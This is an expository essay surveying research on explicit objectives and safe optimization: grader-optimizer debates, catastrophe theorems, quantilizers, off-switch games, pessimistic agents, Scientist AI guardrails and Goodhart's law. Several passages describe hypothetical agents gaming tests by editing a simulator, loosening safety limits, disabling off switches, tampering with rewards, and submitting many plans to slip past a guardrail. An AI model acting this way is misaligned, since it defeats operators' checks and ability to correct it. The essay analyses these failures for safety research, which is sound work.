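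Value-child also makes plans and rates them, so Turner had to explain why the child's rating was different. Turner describes a value as a collection of learned influences on decisions, each active in certain situations. Value-child meets his friends before school, hears them discussing a video game, predicts that he will be distracted in maths, and finds an excuse to leave. The few plans he considers come to mind because he cares about schoolwork. If he thought about his own thinking, he would realize that searching every imaginable plan would turn up one that fooled him. He would not run that search, because being fooled wouldn't get any work done.

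Shah, who had doubted Wentworth's plan to retarget a network's search, agreed that a planner searching a large space of plans would tend to pick the ones its grader overrated, but not that designers should therefore abandon graders. Shah argued that any system capable enough to be useful produces highly selected plans, and that if the selection aims slightly off target, the results will be bad however the system represents its goal. The mother in the story still has to instil the value of hard work somehow, and she might get a boy who instead values challenging things that require hard work. He would enrol in harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades. Similarly, trainers who reward a robot for holding up a picture of diamonds, because they think the diamonds are real, may teach it to value pictures.

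Turner replied that values don't need to be perfect. One student may care slightly more about grades and another slightly more about physics, and both will probably do well at school. A person who loses one small habit connected with sweets, such as salivating at the word when hungry, still likes sweets. A grader has much less room for error, because overrating any one of the plans the actor can come up with is enough to ruin the result.

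Shah answered that critics were worried about a different kind of error from a missing habit. A robot that valued pictures of diamonds, for example, would pursue them with all its intelligence, as competently as any grader optimizer. Shah also thought Turner asked too much of graders, since a grader only has to be good enough that this particular actor can't find its mistakes. It could examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself, and reject plans that made the actor smarter without improving the grader to match.

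Turner also pointed out that people usually consider only about three plans. Shah thought this gave no safety by itself, since some process produced those three, presumably not at random, so the question becomes how the agent generates its plans. Turner agreed that this mattered and thought the answer favoured value-child. An agent rewarded in training for making diamonds learns to think of plans about diamonds, while one rewarded for high scores learns to think of plans such as studying how the grader works. But as Shah observed, the safety then comes from the agent's training history, and Turner's essays had mostly compared finished minds.

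The disagreement was sharpest over Turner's sketch of a program for an agent that values diamonds. The program starts with an empty plan, draws five possible changes from a learned model, predicts their consequences, keeps a change if it raises the diamond score, and repeats until it finds no improvement. Shah said this looked like a standard planner and asked why it was not a grader optimizer. Turner answered that the program's score measured diamonds, whereas a grader optimizer's score would measure the output of a diamond-grader. He added that the two agents would think of different changes to make. Shah still could not find a definition of a grader optimizer that excluded Turner's program but included the designs Turner condemned.

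Shah seems right about this, and it matters for explicit objectives because an engineer who opened either program would find a score, a source of proposals and a loop that keeps whatever scores better. The features that are supposed to make one of them safe are in its learned parts, which people find hardest to read.

Others doubted that Turner's alternative was practical. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, noted that humans consider few plans and still fall for cults and crazy ideologies, some of which they invent themselves. An AI as competent as a whole society would presumably have to search as much as the society does, and might hit on dangerous ideas as often. Turner replied that in most of these cases other people had designed the ideas to win converts, though the example of religions made him more worried about dangerous thoughts. Dai also thought that agents that searched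 for the best plan would outcompete agents that didn't. Turner thought the opposite, because agents that do a full search have to put so much effort into protecting themselves from what they find.

Turner eventually granted that his approach was not obviously better and only seemed more promising on balance. He had conceded earlier that the problem should be fairly tame if an agent has few actions to choose from. That covers today's robotics planners. The robot arm chooses among hand movements of at most 13 centimetres, which leaves little room for anything like the runes. Turner expected seriously deceptive options once an action could be as rich as three paragraphs of English, and an agent that plans over emails, code or instructions to people chooses among options at least that rich.

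### A theorem about competent agents

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) formalizes this worry. In its model, a designer has preferences over outcomes, represented by a true reward function $r^*$ that scores each outcome between −1 and 1. The designer can't write these preferences down in full, so the agent receives a proxy reward $\hat r$, which also scores outcomes but only approximates $r^*$. The agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. A policy is any complete way of behaving, whether a network or a planner produces it.

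Both reward functions depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brought them about, so Marklund and colleagues call such objectives consequentialist. They contrast these with objectives that score actions directly, such as the objective of a system trained to imitate what people do.

How good the proxy is depends on how much information it carries about the true reward, measured in bits by the mutual information $\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat r)$. If the designer describes the preferences in a message of fixed length, and the agent builds the proxy from that message, then the message needs at least this many bits. Human choices between pairs of outcomes, when used to train a reward network, are also such a message, so the mutual information sets a minimum on how much data the designer has to collect.

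The definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. One, called $V_0$, is the best result that any uninformed policy can expect, meaning one chosen without knowledge of the environment or the designer's preferences. The paper's example is a humanoid robot with an untrained network, which falls over and lies there. It achieves nothing, but it also lacks the skill to do much harm.

The other baseline, $\bar V$, is the best expected result from a fully capable agent that maximizes a reward function with no information about the true one. For example, a superintelligent robot might rearrange the world to maximize a random function of its camera images. Marklund and colleagues expect $\bar V$ to be close to zero and $V_0$ to be well above it. They pick a threshold $V^\dagger$ between just above $\bar V$ and $V_0$, and count any expected result below it as catastrophic. How bad a "catastrophe" must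 be therefore depends on the gap between the baselines. If an untrained robot on the floor did only slightly better than a highly capable one maximizing a random reward, a "catastrophe" in this sense would be a minor loss.

The central theorem gives a minimum amount of information for an agent that avoids catastrophe:

$$\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\varepsilon)\right), \qquad \varepsilon = \bar V + \bar\sigma/2$$

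Here $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximizes an uninformed one, so $\varepsilon$ is small when such an agent nearly always produces something worthless. The term $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, in this case two weighted coins that come up heads with probabilities $V^\dagger$ and $\varepsilon$. The number $p$ measures attainability. For each outcome, the highest probability with which an agent that knew the environment could bring it about is averaged over the possible environments, and $p$ is the largest of these averages.

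The proof shows why attainability matters. An agent can't count on reaching the outcome that its proxy ranks first, because that outcome may be impossible in the environment it finds itself in. If it can reach any given outcome only one time in a thousand, it will on average have to go about a thousand places down the ranking. Those thousand outcomes therefore have to be good on average, although outcomes picked without any information are nearly all worthless. Each place on the list costs the designer some bits, and because the theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, the costs add up. (The proof first replaces the proxy with the best estimate of the true reward that anyone could form from it, which can't make the agent do worse and can't add information. A clever choice of proxy therefore doesn't get around the result.)

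For example, if $V^\dagger = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the divergence is about 2.3 bits. If $p$ is one in a thousand, the designer must supply at least 2,300 bits, which is less than a page of text. If $p$ is one in a billion, the minimum is 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to one in a million only raises that to about 1.1 gigabytes. That is a lot of information to supply about someone's preferences, but it is feasible.

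Marklund and colleagues reach much larger numbers. In their example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid, and an outcome is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs. They estimate that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries. But the formula counts only the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, not to describe it in full, and the two amounts are similar only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare. Their argument about attainability is stronger, since the chance of reaching one exact future record could be far smaller than one in a billion.

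People probably don't judge futures one exact record at a time, though. If rewards are independent, knowing that one outcome is good doesn't help predict the reward of any other, however similar, and real preferences aren't like that. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into classes. All outcomes in a class have the same reward, and rewards are independent between classes. The bound keeps its form, but $p$ now measures how reliably an agent can reach a class. Marklund and colleagues argue that $p$ would stay tiny if the outcomes in a class tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

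For a broad class of futures, such as all those in which the agent left the grid as it found it, $p$ would probably be close to 1, because an agent could bring about some member of the class in nearly every environment. The theorem would then require only a few bits. The theorems also assume that what the designer values is independent of what is attainable, but people formed their preferences in the actual world, where only some things are possible. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalization to later work. Until someone supplies it, the theorem is better evidence of how competent optimization can go wrong than of how much information a safe objective needs.

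In the grid example, the proxy counts outages and checks that the software passes regular simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. The software might then fail the tests, so the agent edits the simulator. Both changes improve the score and make a catastrophic blackout more likely. A designer who foresaw either trick could rule it out, and no particular disaster is inevitable, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance. The danger in this model comes from competence, since an agent that took random actions would hardly get a code change accepted. LeCun, by contrast, complains that language models fail on unusual questions.

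A third theorem concerns weaker agents. Marklund and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from the best uninformed policies, and a number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the agent pursues the proxy despite the penalty. They show that however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some positive $\lambda$ give an expected result better than $V_0$, provided that some policies that look equally good in advance sometimes turn out to differ. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The proof uses a proxy made of a little of the true reward and a lot of random noise. At $\lambda = 0$ the agent does no better than the baseline. Increasing $\lambda$ slightly makes it favour the policies that are truly better, because only the true part of the proxy pushes in a consistent direction.

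The paper's summary is that constraining capability by the right amount yields valuable outcomes. The theorem proves only that a gain exists, not that it is large, and it doesn't show how to find the right $\lambda$.

These theorems apply whether or not people can read the objective. They cover a formula that an engineer typed, a network trained on human choices, and any mixture of the two, provided that the objective scores outcomes and stays fixed. Guardrails written in advance count as part of the proxy if they work by giving some outcomes a very low score. In these theorems, the danger comes from competently maximizing any such objective, so making the cost function readable doesn't remove it, and neither does hiding the function inside a network.

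The results apply differently to planners and end-to-end agents. Marklund and colleagues leave open when systems that developers train and then deploy with frozen parameters are safe, and note that some people fear such systems may still behave as if they were maximizing an objective. A planner clearly does maximize its objective, since it does so every time it searches for a plan. How well it does this depends on its world model. The agent in the theorem knows its environment, and today's world models fall far short of that.

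The theorems also assume that the designer sets the objective before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest that designers might do better by updating the objective as they watch the agent act, and by having the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of. LeCun made a similar point to Russell in 2019, saying that objectives must be updatable because nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives. The theorems don't show whether such updating would be enough.

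## The view that the objective should stay and the optimizing be limited

Goldilocks' Law predicts a gain from holding an agent back but doesn't specify how to do it. Several researchers have proposed methods, most of which keep the objective readable to people but change how the agent uses it.

### Picking at random from the good options

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. An ordinary planner takes the action that scores best on the objective. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as the chance that a person doing the same job would take it. It ranks the actions by the objective, keeps the top ones that together make up a fraction $q$ of the total probability, and picks one of those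 at random in proportion to their base probabilities. At $q = 1$ it imitates the base distribution, and as $q$ shrinks it comes closer to ordinary maximizing.

Let $D(a)$ be the base's probability of taking action $a$, and $Q(a)$ the quantilizer's. An action below the cut has $Q(a) = 0$. The actions above it had a total probability of $q$ under the base and must now add up to 1, so the quantilizer scales each one up by $1/q$. Either way $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$. Now let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the harm an action does that nobody wrote into the objective. Then

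$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c]$$

If people doing the job cause a disaster once in 10,000 actions, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ causes one at most once in 100. It reaches that limit only if every disastrous action scores in the top 1%. A maximizer has no such limit, because if the top-scoring action is a disaster, it takes that action every time. The limit is attractive because nobody has to know in advance which actions are disastrous.

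The robot arm in *V-JEPA 2* draws movements at random and keeps the best-scoring ones. If it then carried out one of them, it would roughly be a quantilizer. Instead, it draws new candidates close to the best ones for several more rounds. Each round moves it further from the distribution it started with, so the quantilizer's bound no longer holds.

Turner objected to quantilizers in his 2022 criticism of graders. He asked what the base distribution should be, how anyone would set $q$, and whether any setting would give mostly plans that really make diamonds. A 0.01-quantilizer does about as well as a person's best attempt in a hundred, which may be enough for moving glassware. But if people want a plan that a person would come up with once in a million tries, $q$ has to be near one in a million, and the bound allows about a million times the base's harm. If the base causes disasters once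 in 10,000 actions, the bound doesn't limit how often the quantilizer causes them.

*Embedded Agency* raises the related concern that designers may be tempted to keep lowering $q$. Each reduction seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the agent fails, possibly all at once. *Embedded Agency* also points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to build other quantilizers. MIRI is more hopeful on this point, since handing the job to a maximizer may itself be a bizarre action that is rare in the base distribution.

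Taylor also showed that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster requires three steps in a row, and a person takes each of them one time in a hundred, independently. The person causes the disaster once in a million tries. If the objective ranks each of those steps at the top, an agent that quantilizes every step separately with $q = 0.01$ takes all three with certainty. The bound holds only if the base distribution covers whole plans, and reliable probabilities are much harder to get for whole plans than for single steps.

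The proof also assumes that the unwritten part of the objective contains only harms. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considered unwritten benefits as well. People's behaviour may look acceptable on average because a few very good actions offset some bad ones, and a quantilizer might keep the bad actions and drop the good ones. If the benefits have a known upper limit, a weaker bound still holds. If neither the benefits nor the harms have a limit, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

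Carey then tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks whose scores were deliberately wrong. One rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a maximizer trained on that score leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers beat the maximizers on all three tasks. Hopping with $q = 0.01$ was the only case where they clearly beat networks that copied the human demonstrations. They did somewhat worse than those networks at pinball, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. Carey's quantilizers were only approximate, but on these results the method is better than maximizing a bad score and not much better than copying people.

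Work on softer optimization has continued in two directions. One replaces the ranking with a target range. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes a planner that takes a set of acceptable totals from people, looks for policies whose expected total falls within it, and uses safety criteria to choose among them. The warehouse owner might ask for 5 to 7 minutes and at most 0.2 breakages, which plan B satisfies. Only the expected total has to be acceptable, so if the owner allowed 0.6 breakages, a coin toss between plans A and C would also qualify. It would average 6.5 minutes and 0.5 breakages, but the robot would break a glass half the time.

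An operator of a language model can draw $n$ answers, score them with a learned reward and keep the best. This resembles quantilizing, since no answer becomes more than $n$ times as likely as it was in a single draw. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which selecting harder on a flawed reward must eventually make the answers worse, and offers a procedure, HedgeTune, for finding how hard to select. Such tuning needs a measure of quality other than the flawed reward, so it helps most where people can check the results.

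### An objective the agent is unsure of

Russell told LeCun that the mistake was to give a machine a fixed objective and have it treat that objective as certain. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell wrote with three colleagues, had already described an alternative. The paper's robot aims only to serve a person's preferences. It starts out unsure what those are, and it treats what the person does as evidence about them. Researchers call this an assistance game. An explicit objective in such a system would be a list of possible cost functions with a probability for each.

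In the game, the robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch. Suppose the action is worth 10 to the person if it helps and −10 if it harms.

| Robot's estimate that the action helps | Act at once | Wait, if the person never errs | Wait, if the person errs 5% of the time |
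|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

If the action has a 60% chance of being good, acting at once is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$. Waiting is worth 6, because the person lets the good action through and stops the bad one. The robot therefore leaves the switch alone, and it has no survival instinct to overcome. If the person presses the switch, the robot learns that the action would have done harm.

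If the robot is 100% sure that its action helps, it has nothing to learn from the person. Waiting is then as good as acting if the person never errs. If the person errs even occasionally, waiting is worse, and the robot disables the switch. In general, let $p$ be the robot's estimate of the probability that the action helps and $e$ the person's error rate. Acting is worth $10(2p-1)$ and waiting is worth $10(p-e)$, so waiting is better when $1 - p > e$. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot defers if it thinks it is more likely to be wrong than the person is.

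A robot is sometimes right not to defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But a robot that is confident and mistaken makes the same calculation as one that is confident and right, so it won't defer either.

Uncertainty about the objective does not help unless the robot's world model also captures why people press the switch. A planner that only averages over possible cost functions behaves exactly like one with a single average cost function. If its world model treated presses of the switch as unrelated to whether the action was good, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options. So an engineer adding this uncertainty to a planner would need a world model that predicts people's interventions as a response to how good the plan is.

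A robot's uncertainty about what a person wants also shrinks as it learns. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) had a robot learn a person's taste in risotto from comparisons between recipes with different amounts of butter. They showed that when the person sometimes chooses badly, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's preferences. Each comparison that teaches the robot what someone likes therefore gives it less reason to defer. Designers can't simply make the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, because it then does less for its owner, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

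Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined how a programming mistake changes the result. In one example, a robot has a 10% chance of having a sign error in its reward function, and the error matters half the time. In those 5% of cases, the robot takes an action worth −50 to the person because it believes the action is worth 54. The average loss is 2.5, and the person can gain at most 2, so the person is better off without the robot. Adding an off switch doesn't change this, because the faulty robot learns from the person only which entry in its incorrect reward table applies, and it would carry on under every entry.

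Forcing the robot to obey the switch helps. The person orders the safe action first and presses the switch if the robot disobeys, which gives an average reward of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can find a route on which the switch doesn't work, it takes it. Carey tried rewarding the robot for shutting down, but it then shut down even when it was working properly. Carey also tried giving it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing. This works if avoiding the switch slightly lowers the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly raises the reward, for example because the switch contains useful parts.

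Even a correct robot and a rational person may not be enough if they know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, the assistant knows which version the code is meant for, and all four combinations are equally likely.

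| User's version | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best by allowing the code on version 2.0 and refusing it on version 1.0, for an average of $(-1 + 5)/4 = 1$. If the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average is $(3 - 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75$. The best policy for both of them therefore includes running some code without asking, and it leaves neither worse off on average. So the incentive to defer depended on the person knowing everything relevant. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the person more information, or letting the two exchange a limited amount, can make the assistant defer less.

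The method is no longer confined to toy examples. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes a planner that helps people build houses in Minecraft without being told which of more than $10^{400}$ possible houses they want. It predicts the person's actions and the rewards, plans under that uncertainty, and considerably reduced the number of actions that participants needed. This is good evidence that planners can work with an uncertain objective. The shutdown result is a separate matter, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives the same two conditions for it as the arithmetic does: the agent's uncertainty must be calibrated, and the agent must model people's interventions as reasonably rational.

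### Assuming the worst

Uncertainty about the objective does not address errors in the agent's world model. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that assigns each of many world models a probability of being true. The agent selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches $\beta$, then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result among them. It can also ask a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe, to choose an action for it.

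Suppose a robot is choosing between a new route and its usual one, and has three world models.

| World model | Probability | New route | Usual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 27% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3% | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary planner averages over the models and takes the new route, which scores 0.66 against 0.56 for the usual one. With $\beta = 0.95$, the pessimistic robot considers only the first two models. The worst case is 0.1 for the new route and 0.5 for the usual one, so it takes the usual route. With $\beta = 0.99$, it must also consider the third model. Every plan is then worth 0 in the worst case, so it calls the mentor.

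Cohen and Hutter proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never be the first to make a given kind of event happen, even if its designers never thought of that event. For any world model, there is a second model that agrees with it about everything so far but predicts no reward once the event occurs. Because the event has never occurred, no observation favors the first model over the second. If $\beta$ is high enough for the agent to consider the second model, any plan that causes the event looks worthless in the worst case. Only the mentor can then cause the event for the first time, and the agent learns from what follows.

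In theory this answers Byrnes's objection that penalties on unfamiliar plans would stop an agent from learning anything new. The agent's results eventually match or exceed the mentor's, and it asks for help less and less often. But the calculation is intractable, since the agent has to weigh a vast collection of possible worlds, which must include the real one. The guarantee also depends on the mentor, who might start something harmful without recognizing it.

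An easier way to be cautious is to keep the agent close to a policy people trust. Language model developers already do this in reinforcement learning by penalizing the model for drifting from a base model that only predicts text. They measure the drift by how much evidence, in bits, an observer would gather that the trained model, rather than the base model, was choosing the actions.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that penalizing an agent for departing from a base policy can fail to limit it when the base is itself a learned imitation of a person. In a situation unlike any in its data, a good imitator should be unsure what the person would do, so it has to give some probability to things the person would never do. It gives more to simple behaviours than to complicated ones, and "do whatever earns the most reward" is simple to describe.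 Suppose the imitator gives a one-in-a-million chance that the person would behave that way from now on. An agent that does so incurs a total penalty of about 20 bits, however long it continues.

More training data hardly helps, because there is always some simple event that hasn't happened yet, and the complexity of the simplest one grows extremely slowly as data is added. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. They also trained a language model, Mixtral, with such a penalty and found that it exploited the imitator's failure to rule out simple behaviour, with bad but not catastrophic results.

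The finding also weakens the case for quantilizers, because their bound multiplies the imitator's rate of disaster rather than the person's. Suppose people cause a disaster once in 10,000 actions, but the imitator does so once in 500 in unfamiliar situations. With $q = 0.01$, the bound is 100 times the imitator's rate, which allows a disaster in one action out of 5. Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the principle in their title with "Don't do anything I mightn't do" and using an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure. This would avoid the problem in theory, but that imitator is also intractable, and nobody has been able to test it.

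### A predictor with no goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues go further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) and propose a system, Scientist AI, that does not choose actions. It has a world model that produces theories to explain data, and a second part that weighs those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. It would help scientists do research and engineers build later systems safely. It would also act as a guardrail on another agent by estimating the chance that a proposed action causes harm and blocking the action if that chance is above a limit people have set.

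In a talk that November, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) explained how he would get honest answers from an AI system. Most text records what somebody claimed, which may be false. His team would rewrite the training data so that a doubtful sentence becomes the statement that someone wrote it, and only established facts appear as plain facts. People could then ask questions in the factual form and get what the system has concluded, not what a person would say. The system might still fail to reveal something it could work out, but Bengio argues that, with enough data and computing power, people could trust it whenever it is confident, and should refuse any action it is unsure about. He made the same proposal in *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, an invited talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, where he described the system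 as a monitor that could reject dangerous outputs from untrusted agents.

One objection is that a predictor becomes part of an agent once somebody acts on its answers. Suppose an engineer asks for the chance of success of 1,000 plans and carries out the highest-rated one. This recreates the robot arm's planning loop with the Scientist AI as its world model, so everything Turner said about graders applies. A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts, as an election forecast can. Bengio and colleagues would deal with this by asking the system to predict what would happen in a world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. That works for a forecast, but a guardrail has to influence the world because its job is to stop actions.

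As a guardrail, the Scientist AI would not search for plans, but the agent it checks would. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000. An agent that submits 5,000 harmful plans gets about five through, and one that learned which plans the guardrail misjudges would need far fewer attempts. When asked about the wider system, Bengio acknowledged that engineers would also have to design the agent so that it doesn't exploit the guardrail. So a guardrail of this kind still needs a limit on how hard the agent optimizes against it.

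Training might also produce an agent by accident, for example one that skews its predictions to get more computing power. Bengio argues that this is very unlikely, because predictors that steer the world are as rare among all possible predictors as wins by random play are in Go. If one move in 100 is good and a player has to make 100 good moves, random play wins with a probability of $10^{-200}$. But accurate predictors are also extremely rare among all possible networks, and training finds them because it selects for accuracy. Bengio's argument shows that agency won't appear by pure chance, but not whether training favours it.

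His other conditions matter more. Developers must not train the system on the results of its own predictions in the world, or reward it for reducing future errors, since either would give it an incentive to influence events. People can check whether developers followed these rules, whereas they can't check a claim about what goals a finished network has.

### Limits the planner may not trade away

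A designer who can name the harm can also forbid it outright. Guaranteed Safe AI, a framework that David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and others, including Bengio and Russell, proposed in 2024, does this with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier must prove that the system meets the specification in every case the model allows, or prove a limit on the chance that it doesn't.

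This is stricter than the guardrails in LeCun's design, which the planner checks with the same learned model it used for its search. There, a plan that exploits an error in the model passes the check for the same reason it scored well. A separate verifier, using a model that people have examined, can catch such a plan unless its own model contains the same error.

A penalty in the cost function works differently from a hard limit on risk. If the warehouse owner sets the penalty for injuring a worker at 10,000 minutes, the robot will take a shortcut that saves 2 minutes at a one-in-10,000 risk of injury, because the expected penalty is 1 minute. Raising the penalty to 100,000 minutes stops this, but the robot would still accept the same risk to save 11 minutes. A hard limit of one in a million on the risk of injury would rule out the shortcut in both cases.

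*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a formal reason to keep safety out of the total reward. It proves that, across every environment in a certain class, no single reward added up over time can satisfy all five of the usual requirements for an agent that accepts correction. These environments have an off switch and an action that permanently replaces the agent's rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any it could otherwise earn. An agent that maximizes total reward will therefore usually do best by tampering. But the result is about the class as a whole. A particular warehouse robot may have no way to tamper with anything, so a large penalty can still be good enough there.

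Hard limits have drawbacks too. Faster plans are usually riskier, so a planner choosing the fastest permitted plan will tend to end up just under the limit, where it will favour plans whose risk the model underestimates. A limit on each trip also lets risk accumulate. If each trip has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an injury, 10,000 trips a year carry about a 1% chance of an injury, so an owner who cares about the yearly risk has to set a yearly limit.

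The larger difficulty is that the proof covers only a model of the world. Engineers can write down how a load shifts or how far a robot travels after braking, and proofs about those things are useful. But nobody has a mathematical description of what a tired worker will do in the aisle, let alone how a city would respond to an agent that sends emails and moves money. In those cases, a checker could probably do no better than what Bengio wants, which is to make an estimate by weighing many theories and refuse when they disagree.

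## Does searching harder against an explicit objective make results worse?

Most of these limits reduce performance somewhat, so they are worth having only if harder search can make results worse. It can, but whether it does depends as much on errors in the objective and the world model as on the amount of search.

### Picking the best of many plans

The highest-scoring plan tends to turn out worse than its score, even if the scores are right on average over all the plans. This effect is called the optimizer's curse, and Turner's argument against graders relied on it. Suppose 100 plans are all worth exactly 0, and each score is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be about 2.5, but that plan is still worth 0.

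On its own, the curse causes disappointment but no harm. Suppose the plans' true values also vary, and that both the values and the errors are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. On average, a plan's true value is then half its score. The best of 100 plans scores about 3.5 and is worth about 1.8, and the best of 10,000 scores about 5.4 and is worth about 2.7. Searching more makes the scores more misleading, but it still gets the owner a better plan.

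Things go wrong when some bad plans score very well. Suppose 999 plans in every 1,000 are genuine. Their true values follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their scores are exactly right. The remaining plan exploits a flaw in the scoring. It scores 6, higher than practically any genuine plan, and is worth −2. Let $m_N$ be the average value of the best of $N$ genuine plans. A pool of $N$ plans contains no faulty plan with probability $0.999^N$, so the chosen plan is worth, on average,

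$$0.999^N\, m_N \;-\; 2\,(1 - 0.999^N)$$

| Plans compared | Chance that the pool contains a faulty plan | Average score of the chosen plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 6.0 | −2.0 |

For a pool of 1,000, the formula gives $0.368 \times 3.24 - 0.632 \times 2 \approx -0.07$. The best pool has about 80 plans, but the owner couldn't tell this from the scores, which keep rising as the pool grows. Ordinary testing probably wouldn't reveal the flaw either, since the score is too high by only 0.008 on average over all plans.

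*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proves that, for a broad class of selection methods, including keeping the best of $n$ answers, true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall as in the table, or fall and then rise. An operator who can measure true quality can therefore find roughly where the turn comes by trying a few values of $n$ and checking the results.

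### Which errors do the damage

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out what happens when a score is the true value plus an unrelated error, and found that it depends on how often the error is extreme. If the error is light-tailed, such as a normally distributed one, its probability falls quickly as its size grows. If it is heavy-tailed, the probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so enormous errors occasionally occur, as with gains and losses in financial markets.

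They modeled harder search by accepting only plans that score above a threshold and then raising the threshold. If the error in the scores is light-tailed and the true value has no upper limit, the average value of the accepted plans grows without limit. If the error's tail is much heavier than the value's, the average falls back to that of plans picked without any search, so the search neither helps nor harms. This happens because almost every plan with a very high score is then an ordinary plan with an enormous error.

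Heavy-tailed scores also make the usual penalty for drifting from a trusted model ineffective. Suppose the chance that an answer scores above $t$ is $1/t^3$. A model that gave such answers with probability $1/t$ would raise its average score by about 1 or more. At $t = 1{,}000$, these answers go from one in a billion to one in a thousand, and the penalty is only about 0.02 bits. As $t$ grows, the penalty shrinks toward zero while the gain in score remains.

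Kwa and colleagues tested whether real errors are heavy-tailed in two reward models, which are networks that learn from people's choices to predict which answer a person would prefer. One model's scores for 16,000 chatbot answers roughly followed a normal curve. They also searched for strings of text that this model would overrate. The best one they found was so unlike normal text that a chatbot producing it 1% of the time would drift a long way from its original behaviour but gain less than 0.03 in average reward. These results suggest light tails, although a better search might have found worse strings.

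Under this theory, light-tailed errors should be harmless, yet experiments on reward models had already found that heavy optimization lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments depended on quality. They give an example in which the score is exactly right for any plan worth more than 1 or less than −1, while plans in between get a random, normally distributed error that averages zero. Nearly all the plans that clear a high threshold are then middling ones with a large positive error, so raising the threshold never lifts their average value above 1. The errors in the table have no heavy tail either, since none is larger than 8, and they did harm because they all fell on bad plans.

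A few months later, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguished a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimizing a measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They too assumed that the error was independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped that assumption. When goal and error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, optimizing the measure keeps improving the goal, however the two are correlated. They also constructed a case in which errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest for the worst outcomes, so that optimizing the measure drives the goal to its minimum. The decline is faster when the tail is less heavy, because an extreme error then requires an even worse outcome.

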